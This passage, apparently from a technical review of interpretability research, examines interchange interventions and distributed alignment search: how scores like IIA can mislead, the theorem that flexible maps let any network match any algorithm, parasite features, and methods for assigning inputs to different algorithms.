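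| The relation between the words, and whether "not" is present | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.86 | 0.51 |
| The relation only | 0.91 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.47 |
| The identity of one word | 0.88 | 0.96 | 0.88 | 0.50 |

The paper also reports unrotated scores from a brute-force search on MoNLI. All nine are identical to the scores for the task with two pairs of objects, so they were probably copied by mistake.

In layer 9, one set of 256 directions carries the relation and a separate set of 256 carries the presence of "not", so swapping the whole vector would move both. If later layers relied only on this vector, the network would give the source's answer, which agrees with INFER on only about 51% of MoNLI's ordered pairs. The method used in 2020 could therefore score close to chance at a location where INFER fits perfectly.

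This result supports the cautious "at least" in the 2020 claim. For a very similar network, a much wider match existed, and whole-vector swaps could not have isolated it. But the researchers had changed the network and the location as well as the type of swap. The 2020 BERT network mislabeled about 10% of the negated test examples, and its cliques came from the hypothesis word in row 3. The new result doesn't show that the earlier network followed INFER on all of MoNLI, or how much of the improvement came from the rotation.

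Both tables also report the best score from three runs, measured on the same swaps used to learn the rotation. A rotation in 768 dimensions has about 295,000 adjustable angles. The researchers learned the rotation for INFER's relation and "not" from 24,000 examples, so some of the agreement could come from fitting those examples closely. They plotted scores for unseen swaps separately.

The reanalysis also led the researchers to conclude that BERT was storing the two words and not the relation between them. That conclusion depends on the test for word identity, which may have a gap. To keep the labels valid, the researchers chose replacement words more general or more specific than the word in the base's premise. If the source paired the new word with that same premise word, the source's relation and the new word would predict the same label, so a location that held only the relation would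 pass the test. The paper's description doesn't rule this out, and it is inconsistent, naming the premise word in the main text but the hypothesis word in an appendix.

The 2020 conclusion therefore understated how widely a BERT network can match INFER, but it probably overstated the evidence that the matching state was a relation. A direct comparison with the 2020 result would require building cliques from the results of rotated swaps. *Bucketing the Good Apples* combines the two methods in this way on other tasks. In one experiment, it uses DAS to find a single direction for each two-valued variable, then links two inputs if swapping along that direction succeeds both ways.

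### Networks trained to have the structure

A low score is easier to interpret if we know the test gives a high score when the structure is present. Chemists check this with a positive control, a sample known to contain the substance they are testing for. Interchange intervention training provides a similar control for neural networks. It keeps the alignment fixed and changes the network's weights until swaps give the algorithm's outputs, whereas DAS learns the alignment for a fixed network.

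*Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* presented the training method and introduced IIA as a named measure. DAS came later and reuses the training method's objective.

Geiger and colleagues tested the method on the tasks with handwritten digits and grid-world commands described earlier. The table shows the percentage of swaps that gave the algorithm's output, with and without training on swaps.

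| Test inputs | Ordinary training | Training on swaps |
|---|---|---|
| Digits, as in training | 88.8 | 99.0 |
| Digits in new positions | 20.6 | 94.9 |
| Commands with new color combinations | 44.3 | 70.6 |
| Commands with new size combinations | 35.6 | 65.2 |
| Commands with targets in a new direction | 0.0 | 5.2 |
| Commands requiring longer routes | 0.3 | 4.8 |

On the digit task, the test gives scores of 95% to 99% when the structure is present. The networks had hardly learned the parts of the task in the last two rows, so the scores of about 5% there don't mean that the test is insensitive. Even without swaps, the networks produced the correct sequence of actions for only 0.3% of commands with new directions and 10.2% of those with longer routes. We can learn little about how a network handles other inputs from its score on inputs it can't handle.

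The digit experiment also shows why scores should be measured on unseen inputs. In the version in the table, the training swaps could move a digit's state from one position in the image to another. When the researchers allowed swaps only between matching positions, the network scored 99.5% on the training images but 16.9% on digits in new positions.

On MQNLI, training BERT to hold the relation between the verb phrases at the first sentence's verb brought IIA close to 100% from layer 6 onward. The researchers used 20 sources for each of 50,000 bases and tried to make half of the swaps impactful. Accuracy was lower when they aligned the relation with the first few layers, perhaps because information from the other words hadn't yet reached the verb.

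In their 2021 study, Geiger and colleagues searched for this relation at the opening marker, the separators and the quantifiers before the objects, but not at the verb. If BERT had stored the relation there after ordinary training, they would have missed it. But the control doesn't show that BERT keeps the relation at the verb without being trained to.

The control is also partly circular, because the network is trained to pass the same swaps that IIA then counts. *InterpBench* (Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2024) tested this weakness on small networks built like language models and trained to carry out known programs. Networks with an IIA of 100% still used parts that had no role in the program, and swapping those parts changed the output. *InterpBench* fixed this with a stricter training method that also swaps those parts and penalizes any change in the output.

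Reliable controls are still difficult to make. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) applied the stricter method to 30 programs but had to exclude all but eight. One took too long to compile, and the trained networks for the other 21 failed to reproduce the program's behavior on new inputs.

### What a low score can mean

A low IIA has at least four possible causes, even when the network performs the task well. The table gives an example of each and an experiment that could help identify it.

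| Cause | Example | Useful experiment |
|---|---|---|
| The network has no such variable | A network adds three digits in one step | Test whether a rival algorithm predicts the same swaps better |
| The location is wrong | The 2021 search left out the verb | Search other tokens and layers |
| The form of the alignment is wrong | The variable lies at 45° to the units | Learn a rotation |
| The search is too limited | A search tries 32 of 600 million sets of units | Use more starting points, and run the same search on a network trained to have the variable |

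A November 2026 result shows how several of these explanations can remain open. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* looked for the carry, the amount passed from one column to the next in arithmetic, in two versions of a language model. Boundless DAS learned directions in layer 7, just before the model computed the relevant column. Swapping them produced the exact answer the algorithm predicted on only 1.6% of new problems in one version and 12.5% in the other.

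A location with no effect on the answer would score 0% here, because every swap should have changed one digit of the answer. These scores are therefore not comparable with the 50% baseline on MoNLI. The directions hardly worked even before the researchers tried them on new problems. Their success rates were only 3.1% and 9.4% on the problems used to choose among three runs of the search.

The method learned a rotation, so the shortfall can't be due to a restriction to individual units. But the model may keep the carry at another location, spread it over several tokens, or store it in a form that no rotation can isolate. Three runs may also have been too few, or the model may not use a separate carry at all. The researchers could test the search by training a copy of the model to hold the carry at the same location and running Boundless DAS on the copy. If DAS found the carry there, a failed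 search would be a less likely explanation for the original shortfall. A more flexible map might raise the score, but with enough flexibility, a search can find a match even in a network that doesn't use the algorithm.

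## Can the search be so flexible that any network implements any algorithm?

The philosopher Hilary Putnam raised a version of this worry about physical objects in 1988, when he argued that ordinary objects implement every finite automaton, a simple machine that moves between states by fixed rules. Suppose an automaton goes from state A to state B and back to A. A rock warming up over three minutes passes through three slightly different physical states. If we let the first and third stand for A and the second for B, the rock's history matches the automaton's.

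David Chalmers replied that this mapping covers only what happened to the rock. The automaton's rules also specify what would have happened from other states, and a system implements the automaton only if it would have followed those rules from those states too. He also required separate parts of the system to hold separate parts of the automaton's state. Interchange interventions test what would happen if one part of a state were different, so they seem to meet Chalmers's standard. But they can't rule out trivial mappings if researchers can translate the network's states into the algorithm's variables in any way they like.

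### A theorem about unrestricted maps

Distributed alignment search (DAS) rotates a network's state before swapping part of it. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* asks what happens if we replace the rotation with any reversible map, however complicated. A reversible map always gives different states different coordinates, so we can convert the coordinates back into a state after the swap.

*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* proves that, for any algorithm that solves the task, there are maps under which the network passes every swap, including swaps of several variables at once. The theorem assumes that:

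1. The possible inputs can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, as texts and digital images can.
2. Different inputs leave different states at every layer.
3. At every layer, each possible answer has some state that produces it.
4. The network is large enough to give each of the algorithm's variables a unit of its own, in the right order, with at least one unit to spare in every layer.
5. The network gives the right answer on every input.

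None of these assumptions concerns how the network computes its answers. The paper argues that they are realistic. For instance, it proves that the second almost always holds for transformers, the type of network that includes BERT and GPT-2, when their weights are still random.

A network that adds three digits in one step illustrates the proof. Suppose its hidden state is different for each of the 1,000 inputs, and we want to show that it first computes x + y, although it doesn't.

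1. Read each input's digits as a single number, so that (1, 2, 3) becomes 123. Map the state for each input to two coordinates that both equal this number. The state for (1, 2, 3) becomes (123, 123).
2. Let the first coordinate stand for x + y. The definition allows this, because the first coordinate identifies the input and the input determines x + y.
3. Swap the first coordinate from (4, 5, 6) into (1, 2, 3). This gives (456, 123), which no real input produces.
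4. We haven't yet decided which network state (456, 123) should convert back to. The algorithm's answer is 4 + 5 + 3 = 12, so choose any unused state that makes the network output 12.
5. Do the same for the other 998,999 mixed pairs of coordinates.

The network now passes all 1,000,000 swaps without adding x and y as a separate step. The map contains a table of the algorithm's answers, and the network only has to turn each chosen state into an output. With another table, we could equally well show that the network first computes y + z. We never run out of states, because a state is a list of real numbers and infinitely many lists lead to each answer.

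This construction also satisfies Chalmers's requirement about what would have happened, since every swap has the result the algorithm predicts. Geiger and colleagues therefore treat the theorem as a stronger triviality argument than the ones philosophers had discussed. They write that if we allow every translation, "every neural network implements every algorithm" under minimal conditions.

### Perfect scores on untrained language models

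The theorem shows that such maps exist, but not that a search would find them, so *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* also trained maps on Pythia, a family of small language models. The task was to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the answer is "Juana". The algorithm has one intermediate variable, which records whether the giver is the first or second person named. Swapping in the opposite value should change the answer to the other name.

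The maps were reversible neural networks with up to eight layers. At a middle layer of the language model, they reached an IIA of 100% even when the model's weights were random. An untrained model can't do this task, so the ability to name the right person must have come from training the map. These models also violate the theorem's fifth assumption, so the experiment shows the problem extends beyond the cases the theorem covers.

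The largest of the models, with 410 million parameters, began to learn the task after about 3,000 training steps. The score depended on the map as well as on how much the model had learned:

| Map | IIA as the model trained |
|---|---|
| Eight-layer network | Close to 100% at every stage, including before training |
| Four-layer network | Similar, but with a clear dip at step 1,000 |
| One- or two-layer network | Reached 100% only later in training |
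| Linear | Rose roughly with the model's accuracy and was close to 100% at the end |

Even when fully trained, the two smallest models did not learn the task, and they had a lower IIA than their untrained versions. So with a flexible enough map, a higher IIA does not indicate that a model is better at the task.

A small untrained network also scored over 80% on the task of deciding whether two pairs of objects are alike. Geiger and colleagues are somewhat reassured that suitable maps were hard to find, and write that reversible networks could not learn them. But in that experiment, the search seems to have failed only for the algorithm that stores the first object.

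### Linear maps can connect unrelated directions

Allowing only linear maps prevents the map from containing an arbitrary table of answers, but Sutter and colleagues showed in 2026 that linear maps can still produce false matches, which they call parasite features. Their first example is a language model that makes verbs agree with their subjects. They imagine adding a unit to one layer that encodes the subject's gender, with −1 for masculine and +1 for feminine. Nothing later in the network reads this unit, so the model behaves exactly as before.

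The false hypothesis is that the model chooses a singular or plural verb based on the subject's gender, so "the man next to the counter" would take "is" and "the woman next to the counter" would take "are".

A numerical example shows how a swap could support this. Suppose a direction in the same layer controls the verb, making it plural if the state's coordinate along that direction is above 0 and singular if the coordinate is below 0. Both subjects are singular, so let this coordinate be −0.5 for both. With the gender coordinate first, the state is (−1, −0.5) for the man and (1, −0.5) for the woman.

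DAS can align the supposed variable with the diagonal between the two axes. The woman's state differs from the man's by (2, 0), and the component of this difference along the diagonal is (1, 1). Adding it to the man's state gives (0, 0.5), so the model continues with "are". The table shows all four swaps.

| Base | Source | State after the swap | Model's verb | Verb the hypothesis predicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
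| Man | Man | (−1, −0.5) | is | is |
| Man | Woman | (0, 0.5) | are | are |
| Woman | Man | (0, −1.5) | is | is |
| Woman | Woman | (1, −0.5) | is | are |

The hypothesis fails only in the last row, where the swap changes nothing and the model correctly uses "is" for a woman. Both impactful swaps succeed, so a researcher who counted only those would report a perfect score for a variable the model doesn't have.

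In this example, a rotation can't move the verb coordinate by more than 1, so if the singular subjects were at −3, no rotation would make the verb plural. But a general linear map can also stretch the space, so a small difference in gender can move the verb coordinate by any amount.

### Three assumptions

Sutter and colleagues prove that a linear map of this kind exists if:

- Some direction steers the output. Pushing the state far enough one way along it gives one of the two outputs, and pushing it far enough the other way gives the other.
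- Some direction separates the inputs into the two groups that the supposed variable distinguishes.
- The two groups are far enough apart along the separating direction, compared with the spread within each group. The separating and steering directions also can't be parallel.

The last assumption is there because a single amount of stretching has to work for every swap. Let λ be how far the state moves along the steering direction for each unit of difference between source and base. Suppose the groups are at least d apart and each is at most s wide. Swaps between the groups have to move the state by more than some distance p, which is enough to carry even the furthest state past the threshold. Swaps within a group must move it by less than g, the distance from the threshold to the nearest state. We therefore need λd > p and λs < g, and a suitable λ exists whenever

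g ÷ s > p ÷ d.

Nothing here requires the network to connect the two directions in its own computation. The proof does assume that the network's ordinary answers match the algorithm's, although the paper doesn't list this assumption. Swapping an input with itself changes nothing, so an algorithm that gives a different answer from the network fails immediately, as in the last row of the table. Sutter and colleagues also prove a version for rotations, under stricter conditions.

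They then trained maps on ordinary models without adding any units. These maps rotated the state, then applied a general linear step to only two of the rotated coordinates. This was enough to make the subject's gender control the verb in Pythia 1B.

### The carry in two-digit addition

Many researchers would expect a model that adds 27 and 64 to represent the carried 1, whereas none would seriously propose that gender determines whether a verb is plural. MIB, the benchmark for locating variables, includes the carry hypothesis for Llama 3.1 8B, which gets over 99% of two-digit additions right. If the base is 27 + 64 and the source is 18 + 11, which has no carry, replacing the base's carry with the source's should change the answer from 91 to 81.

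Rotations failed to find this variable, but the slightly more flexible maps found it. Sutter and colleagues then looked for evidence that Llama uses the two directions their map found at layer 20.

They removed both directions from the model's state and let it finish its additions. Accuracy fell from 99.1% to 98.8%, while removing two random directions left it at 99.12%, plus or minus 0.13 points over ten trials. If the ones digits are random, 45% of additions involve a carry, so a model that could no longer carry might be right only about 55% of the time. The 0.3-point drop is larger than the typical variation among random directions, so Llama may use the two directions slightly. But the drop is small enough to be strong evidence that Llama doesn't depend on them for most carries. It isn't proof, since language models can sometimes compensate for a missing part, as Sutter and colleagues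 point out.

They also trained maps so that swapping the carry would change the answer by some number n other than 10. For every n from 1 to 9, the maps succeeded on at least 96.6% of swaps. Correct addition never involves adding 7 for a carry, so the success with 10 is poor evidence that Llama uses these directions to carry.

Finally, they moved the model's state to many points in the two-dimensional space and recorded how the output changed. Additions with a carry differed from those without one along one diagonal, but the output changed along the other diagonal. When they did the same for ordinary subject-verb agreement, singular subjects were already in the region that gives singular verbs, and plural subjects were in the region that gives plural verbs.

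These results show that a map can pass the standard test for a plausible variable without finding it. They don't show that Llama has no carry variable, since Llama might represent the carry in a form that linear maps can't isolate.

### The dispute over "interpretability illusions"

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) had already described a closely related problem. A direction in a network's state can combine a "disconnected" part, which distinguishes the inputs but has no effect on later layers, with a "dormant" part, which could change the output but has the same value on both inputs. Swapping the inputs' values along the combined direction uses the difference in the disconnected part to activate the dormant part.

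The gender example has this form if all the subjects are singular. Copying the woman's whole state into the man's run leaves the verb as "is", but copying only the diagonal part changes it to "are".

Makelov and colleagues found a real case in a task where a model must work out who receives something. DAS found a direction in one of the model's MLP layers, which process each token separately. Swapping along that direction seemed to transfer information about the positions of the names, although earlier work had found that this layer contributed almost nothing to the task. Makelov and colleagues concluded that such a swap can create a variable instead of locating one that the model already uses.

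A similar effect appeared in experiments that changed the facts a model recalls. Swapping along one direction was roughly equivalent to a standard method of editing the model's weights. This could explain why such edits work even in layers where the fact doesn't seem to be stored.

They also considered whether the layer really contains two representations of the same variable whose effects normally cancel out. They thought this unlikely, because their results suggested that nearly every MLP layer between two communicating parts of a model would then contain such a pair. But they didn't reject swaps of this kind in general. They used DAS to find a direction that does carry the positions of the names, and confirmed its role with further experiments. That direction was in the running state that each layer reads and adds to, called the residual stream, which they considered less prone to the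 illusion.

Zhengxuan Wu, Atticus Geiger and others published a reply in 2024. By then Geiger was also an author of the conference version of the paper they were answering. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter and colleagues summarize the reply as saying that a faithful representation can lie at an angle to the directions that later layers ignore, so a swap isn't suspect just because it uses some of those directions. They say Wu and colleagues also argued that the illusions may come from how researchers evaluate swaps, and depend on how one defines causality.

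A small example supports the reply's main point. Suppose two units both equal 1 when a statement is true and −1 when it is false, but only the second affects later layers. The diagonal direction separates true from false statements, and half of it lies in the first unit. Swapping along the diagonal still switches the second unit between the two values it ordinarily takes, so it transfers a real variable.

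It is therefore better to judge a direction by whether the part that later layers read differs between the two inputs in ordinary runs. That part differs in this example but not in the gender example. A direction shouldn't be rejected just because later layers ignore some of it. Sutter and colleagues regard Makelov's illusions as a special case of parasite features. In parasite features generally, the separating direction need not be ignored, because it may carry something the model uses elsewhere, and the steering direction need not be dormant, because it may be active on other inputs.

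### When a part has more effect than the whole

*Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) proposes comparing a learned swap with a swap of the whole state at the same place. The whole-state swap involves no training, so its effect comes only from states the network produced by itself. In the case that Makelov and colleagues studied, swapping along the learned direction shifted the model's preference between the names by 46.7%, while swapping the layer's whole state shifted it by 8% the other way.

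Tanyel and Ayvaz prove that if we split a state into perpendicular parts, the effects of swapping each part separately add up approximately to the effect of swapping the whole state. A part can have more effect than the whole only if the other parts change the output in the opposite direction. In the gender example, swapping along the diagonal changes the man's verb coordinate by +1, and swapping along the perpendicular diagonal changes it by −1. The total is 0, which is also the effect of swapping the whole state.

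Tanyel and Ayvaz also found that DAS tends to select parts with an exaggerated effect, because its usual training objective keeps rewarding a swap for making the desired answer more likely even after the answer has changed. Across six small models tested on a set of film reviews, directions learned this way at the last state before the output had 2.0 to 4.8 times the effect of replacing the entire input. When they changed only the objective, to match the effect of replacing the input, most of the excess disappeared. IIA can hide such an excess because it counts a swap as successful however far the output moves past the threshold.

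This comparison works when the algorithm's answer after the swap matches the source's own answer, but it is less suitable for INFER. If we swap the whole input from the pug sentences into the tree sentences, the label stays at "entailment", but swapping only *lexrel* should change it to "neutral". Swapping along a correct direction for *lexrel* would then have more effect than swapping the whole state, because the whole state also transfers the absence of "not".

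### How researchers could limit the search

One response is to decide in advance which maps to allow, based on an assumption about how networks store information. We could assume that each variable has its own units and allow only groups of units, or assume that variables correspond to directions and allow rotations and other linear maps. Geiger and colleagues build this choice into their definition, so a network implements an algorithm only relative to a class of maps.

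It is hard to justify a choice of which maps to allow. In the Pythia experiment, the linear map's score followed the model's accuracy more closely than the flexible maps' scores did, which makes the linear map seem more trustworthy. But *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* could not turn this intuition into a formal argument. Geiger and colleagues knew of no causal variable with a non-linear representation in a large pretrained language model, though small recurrent networks store sequences in a non-linear form. Other researchers have found that language models arrange numbers along a helix and days of the week around a circle. A search limited to linear maps could miss variables stored in such forms, but more flexible maps make false matches easier to find.

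Another response is to require the match to hold on new inputs. The table of answers in the theorem's proof covers every possible input, but a researcher has to learn the map from examples. When the Pythia experiment used different names for training and testing, IIA was low on the test names. The map had apparently been fit to particular names rather than to the order in which people appear.

Geiger and colleagues make generalization central to their reply. They are willing to accept that a network implements an algorithm under any reversible map, because such a map gives perfect control over the network's output. But they argue that a claim of implementation can be true without being a good explanation, which should predict what the system will do in new situations. For example, if a child decides whether two pairs of pictures are alike by judging each pair separately, we would expect the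 child to succeed with pictures of arrows as well as faces. An algorithm that exists only in a contrived map gives no reason to expect the network to generalize in this way.

This is a sensible way to separate the two questions, but it makes saying that a network implements an algorithm a very weak claim by itself. If any network that solves a task implements every algorithm for it, we learn nothing about BERT from the claim that it implements INFER until we know which maps the researchers allowed.

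Generalization also doesn't rule out parasite features. Sutter and colleagues trained a map on Llama 3.1 8B so that an entertainment word in a review pushed the model toward "positive" and a food word toward "negative". When they tested it on nouns and adjectives not used in training, swapping in the other topic still made the intended answer an average of 37 times more likely relative to the alternative. The map generalized because Llama distinguishes food from entertainment in new sentences too, even though it doesn't use that distinction to judge whether a review is positive.

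Researchers therefore need to check whether the network uses the directions in normal operation. They can remove the directions and see whether performance falls, as Sutter and colleagues did for the carry, but this can't test a direction for a task the model doesn't perform. They can also test whether the same directions control an unrelated output just as well. If they do, success on the intended output is weak evidence that the network uses them.

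### How far this affects the early studies

The theorem hardly affects the 2020 and 2021 studies, because they trained no maps. They replaced the whole vector at a location, which left no mixed coordinates for which a researcher could choose a convenient state. No rotation or other reversible map of that vector could therefore have changed their results.

These swaps could still produce unusual combinations, because BERT's vectors at all the other tokens came from the base. A whole vector could therefore activate a normally inactive pathway, but only by accident, because the method didn't search for vectors with that effect.

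The researchers were free to choose locations and subsets of examples. The 2020 study had only 36 candidate locations, but the number of ways to choose 98 examples from 2,678 has 182 digits. Training a map can make a failed swap succeed, but choosing a subset can only leave failed swaps out. The appropriate controls for the early studies are therefore those described earlier, such as shuffled values of *lexrel* and new examples.

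The objection matters more for the 2023 reanalysis of MoNLI, in which learned rotations reached an IIA of 1.00 at layer 9. A rotation can't contain a table of answers, but it can connect a direction that separates "forward" from "reverse" with another that affects the label. BERT very likely has both, because probes could decode *lexrel* at almost every location and the network has to produce a label. A direct test would remove the 256 directions that DAS assigned to the relation and measure BERT's accuracy on MoNLI. If accuracy stayed close to 100%, the perfect score would be much weaker evidence that BERT uses those directions to represent the relation.

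## What does the network do on inputs the algorithm does not fit?

The clique searches of 2020 and 2021 left most inputs outside the matching set, and neither study described how BERT processed them, though it labeled most of them correctly. In *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025) propose that a network can be in different computational states for different inputs. At a given layer, it might have added two of three numbers for one input but still hold all three separately for another, so a different algorithm would describe the layer in each case.

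### Adding three numbers

Pîslar and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers, until it could add any three numbers from 1 to 10. They wrote seven algorithms with one intermediate variable each. Three store a single number (x, y or z), three store the sum of two numbers, and the last stores the complete sum and returns it. They used DAS to look for each variable in every layer, searching the states of all the tokens together and allowing up to 256 directions.

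Up to layer 4, swaps of x, y and z each had a high IIA, so the network had not yet added the numbers. By layer 11, only swaps of the complete sum succeeded. The change between these layers was gradual. There, the algorithm that stores x + y and the one that stores z did better than those that store other partial sums or single numbers, but neither fully matched the network. GPT-2 reads from left to right, so when it processes y, it can use x but not z. This probably explains why x + y did better than y + z and x + z.

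The complete sum had an IIA of 100% in every layer, including those where no addition had happened. Under this algorithm, which Pîslar and colleagues call the trivial model, every swap should produce the source's answer. Swapping three separate numbers does that as well as swapping their total, so the perfect score shows only that the 256 directions carry everything the answer depends on.

The partial sums have a milder version of the same problem. As with the two words in MoNLI, a location that stores both x and y without adding them passes every test for x + y. The evidence that a location stores the sum is therefore strongest where swaps of x + y succeed and swaps of x or y alone fail.

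Pîslar and colleagues concluded from the intermediate scores that a layer represents different quantities for different inputs. The scores alone don't establish this, since scattered errors could also produce them.

### Assigning inputs to algorithms

To find out which inputs fit which algorithm, the researchers gave every pair of inputs a weight for each algorithm. The weight is 1 if the swap works in both directions, 0.5 if it works in one and 0 if it works in neither. For example, with the inputs (1, 2, 3) and (4, 5, 6) and the algorithm that stores x + y, the swap should give 9 + 3 = 12 when the first input is the base and 3 + 6 = 9 when the second is. If the network returns 12 and 15, the weight is 0.5 because only the first swap worked.

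The average weight within a group of inputs is the group's IIA, which Pîslar and colleagues use as their measure of faithfulness. They set a minimum for it and build the groups greedily:

1. For each algorithm, rank the inputs by their links to other inputs, with the best-connected first.
2. Add inputs in that order, as long as the average weight stays at or above the minimum.
3. Give the largest group to its algorithm, and repeat with the inputs that remain.
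4. Leave any inputs that fit nowhere to the trivial model.

The strength of the combined hypothesis is the share of inputs assigned to a nontrivial model. The 2020 clique search resembles the special case with one algorithm and a minimum of 100%.

This example has five inputs, A to E, and two algorithms. Pairs not in the table have a weight of 0.

| Pair | Algorithm that stores x + y | Algorithm that stores y + z |
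|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1 | 0 |
| A and C | 1 | 0 |
| B and C | 0.5 | 0 |
| A and D | 0.5 | 0 |
| C and D | 0 | 0.5 |
| D and E | 0 | 1 |

Suppose the minimum is 80%. For x + y, we start with A and B, whose average is 1. Adding C gives (1 + 1 + 0.5) ÷ 3, or 0.83, so we keep C. Adding D would lower the average to 3 ÷ 6, or 0.5, so we leave it out. For y + z, D and E form a group, and adding C would lower the average to 0.5. We assign A, B and C to x + y, which has the larger group, and D and E to y + z. The strength is then 100%. With x + y alone, the strength would be 60%.

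If we raise the minimum to 100%, C no longer fits with A and B. It doesn't fit with D and E either, so we assign it to the trivial model, which is perfectly faithful but explains nothing, and the strength falls to 80%. This is the trade-off between faithfulness and strength. We can explain more inputs if we accept more failed swaps.

### Results on arithmetic and logic

On layer 7 of the adding network, combinations of algorithms covered more inputs than any single algorithm when the minimum was 90% or higher, and the combination of all the candidates covered the most. At 80%, combining them made no difference.

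The second task was to evaluate logical formulas such as "not ((not X) and Y)". X and Y are each true or false, "not" can appear in three places, and the connective is "and" or "or", which gives 64 inputs. One algorithm stores whether there is a "not" in front of X. Another stores X′, the value of X after applying any such "not". At layer 10, with a minimum of 100%, single algorithms covered at most half of the inputs, while these two together covered 75%. The first algorithm combined with one that also applies the outer "not" to X′ covered 88%.

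An inert location, one that has no effect on the network's answer, would fit 50% of the inputs with one algorithm and 75% with both, exactly as reported. X′ affects the answer in only half of the 64 formulas. For instance, "X′ or true" is true whatever X′ is. On the 32 formulas where X′ has no effect, the algorithm that stores X′ predicts that no swap will change the answer, so an inert location passes every test. Of the other 32 formulas, 16 have a "not" in front of X. Swaps among these 16 don't change whether the "not" is there, so the other algorithm also predicts no change, and an inert location fits these formulas too.

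The 88% result is better evidence, because an inert location could reach at most 75% with that pair too. But even at a minimum of 80%, where every algorithm covered all 64 inputs, the test was easy, because about 75% of all swaps should leave the answer unchanged for the algorithms described here. As with the cliques, requiring many impactful swaps in each group would help.

Arithmetic is a harder test. At an inert location, the algorithm that stores x fits only inputs with the same x, which are 100 of the 1,000.

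### Does the assignment predict new inputs?

Adding algorithms tends to increase coverage whether or not the network uses them. At the inert location in the arithmetic example, we can assign 100 inputs with the same x to the first algorithm, 90 of the remaining inputs with the same y to the second, and 81 of those still left with the same z to the third. Together, the three algorithms cover 27.1% of inputs with perfect faithfulness, compared with 10% for one algorithm. If every input had its own algorithm, faithfulness would be trivially perfect because there would be no swaps to test.

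The faithfulness score also excludes swaps between groups. If two algorithms are each assigned 500 of the 1,000 inputs, the score excludes half of the million ordered pairs. Those swaps could show whether the two groups use different variables.

A real difference in computational state should follow some rule that also works for new inputs. Pîslar and colleagues illustrate their definition with such a rule, in which the network adds x and y first if x is at most 3, and y and z first if x is 4, 5 or 6. But their search returns a list of inputs rather than a rule, and they used every possible input both to build the groups and to score them. They could instead have built the groups from 700 inputs, trained a classifier to predict an input's group from x, y and z, and tested swaps among the other 300.

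*Bucketing the Good Apples* includes such a test in its list-recall experiment. A Gemma model reads ten statements like "John fills a cup with beer" and then answers a question such as who filled the cup. The hypothesis is that the model stores the position of the relevant statement. Only 24% of pairs of prompts could be swapped in both directions. The prompts that fit the hypothesis were mostly about the first three statements or the last one. When this simple rule was used to select unseen prompts, 90% of swaps succeeded. Selecting them with a classifier that used features of the model's internal state raised this to 98%.

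This is good evidence that the boundary is real, but it doesn't show what the model does with the statements in the middle, or even that it uses a different algorithm there. A single algorithm can explain groups of inputs that the network seems to handle differently, as the same paper's experiment with "(A and B) or C" shows. Swaps of the final answer worked well among inputs where "A and B" was false and among those where it was true, but not between the two groups, which could have suggested that the network had two states. When the researchers added "A and B" to the algorithm as a separate variable, DAS found it almost perfectly at another location, and the expanded algorithm explained both groups.

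### Several mechanisms at once

Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, studied what happens in the middle of such lists. Suppose the base is "Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, Tim loves tea" and asks what Tim loves. The source is "Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam, Tim loves tea" and asks what Ann loves. The researchers swapped the state at the last token, just before the model retrieves its answer. Three possible mechanisms predict three different answers:

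| What the state carries | Answer after the swap |
|---|---|
| The position of the statement (second) | jam |
| The name in the question (Ann) | ale |
| A pointer to the source's own answer (pie) | pie |

With 20 statements, position was almost the only thing that determined the answer at the beginning and end of the list. In the middle, the name and the pointer mattered more. Position accounted for only about 20% of answers there, and many others came from statements close to the right position. The same pattern appeared in nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters.

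Gur-Arieh and colleagues then built on the idea of combining models, but let all three mechanisms contribute to every answer. If the mechanisms point to statements p, n and r, the score of statement i is

score(i) = bell curve around p + (a bonus if i = n) + (a bonus if i = r).

The bell curve is wider for positions in the middle, and the sizes of the bonuses depend on n and r. For each of the 20³, or 8,000, combinations of p, n and r, the researchers averaged the model's answer probabilities over 150 swaps. They fitted the formula to 70% of the combinations and split the rest between validation and testing.

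On a similarity scale from 0 to 1, the formula averaged 0.95. An algorithm that used only the exact position scored 0.44, below the 0.50 from giving every statement the same probability. When the question asked for the last item in a statement, removing the name lowered the score from 0.94 to 0.75. When it asked for the first item, removing the name barely changed the score, but removing the pointer lowered it from 0.95 to 0.69.

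This is a better test than scoring the inputs used for the assignment, but it is still fairly easy, because each held-out combination has close neighbors among the fitted ones and the formula predicts averages over many prompts, not individual answers. The balance between the mechanisms also changed when the researchers put long filler text between the statements.

Several mechanisms contribute to the same answer in a model like this, so it would be wrong to assign each input to one algorithm. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) had already described a more extreme case in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*. They found that about 200 neurons in each of Llama3-8B's later layers were enough for most of its performance on questions such as 226 − 68. Many of these neurons respond to a simple pattern. For example, one is active in subtractions with a result between 150 and 180, and makes those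 answers slightly more likely.

The researchers could match 91% of the important neurons to patterns of this kind. When they switched off all the neurons for one pattern, accuracy on questions with that pattern fell by an average of 29 points from about 95%, and it fell less on other questions. They concluded that the model uses a "bag of heuristics" rather than a single coherent algorithm.

### One algorithm, used for several tasks

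*Arithmetic in the Wild* (May 2026) suggests that such neurons can work together to add numbers. The study examined how Llama 3.1 8B answers questions such as which month is six months after August. The model represents the months as points around a circle, so it might find the answer by moving around that circle. It could also add 6 to 8, the number for August, and then convert 14 to February.

The researchers used DAS to track information at the last token. Just before the MLP in layer 18, they could swap the starting month and the number of months separately with an IIA above 95%. Just after the MLP, the IIA for the starting month was about 80 points lower, while the IIA for the answer reached 100%. Ordinary addition showed a similar pattern in the same layer.

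The researchers then swapped states between tasks. "One month after August" and "thirteen months after August" both lead to September, but their sums are 9 and 21. If the layer stored only the month, both states should have the same effect on an ordinary addition. But their effects differed, and the model gave the predicted sum in over 60% of swaps from months to addition, counting answers exactly 100 too high. The researchers had learned the directions for each task separately, so these swaps test a new prediction.

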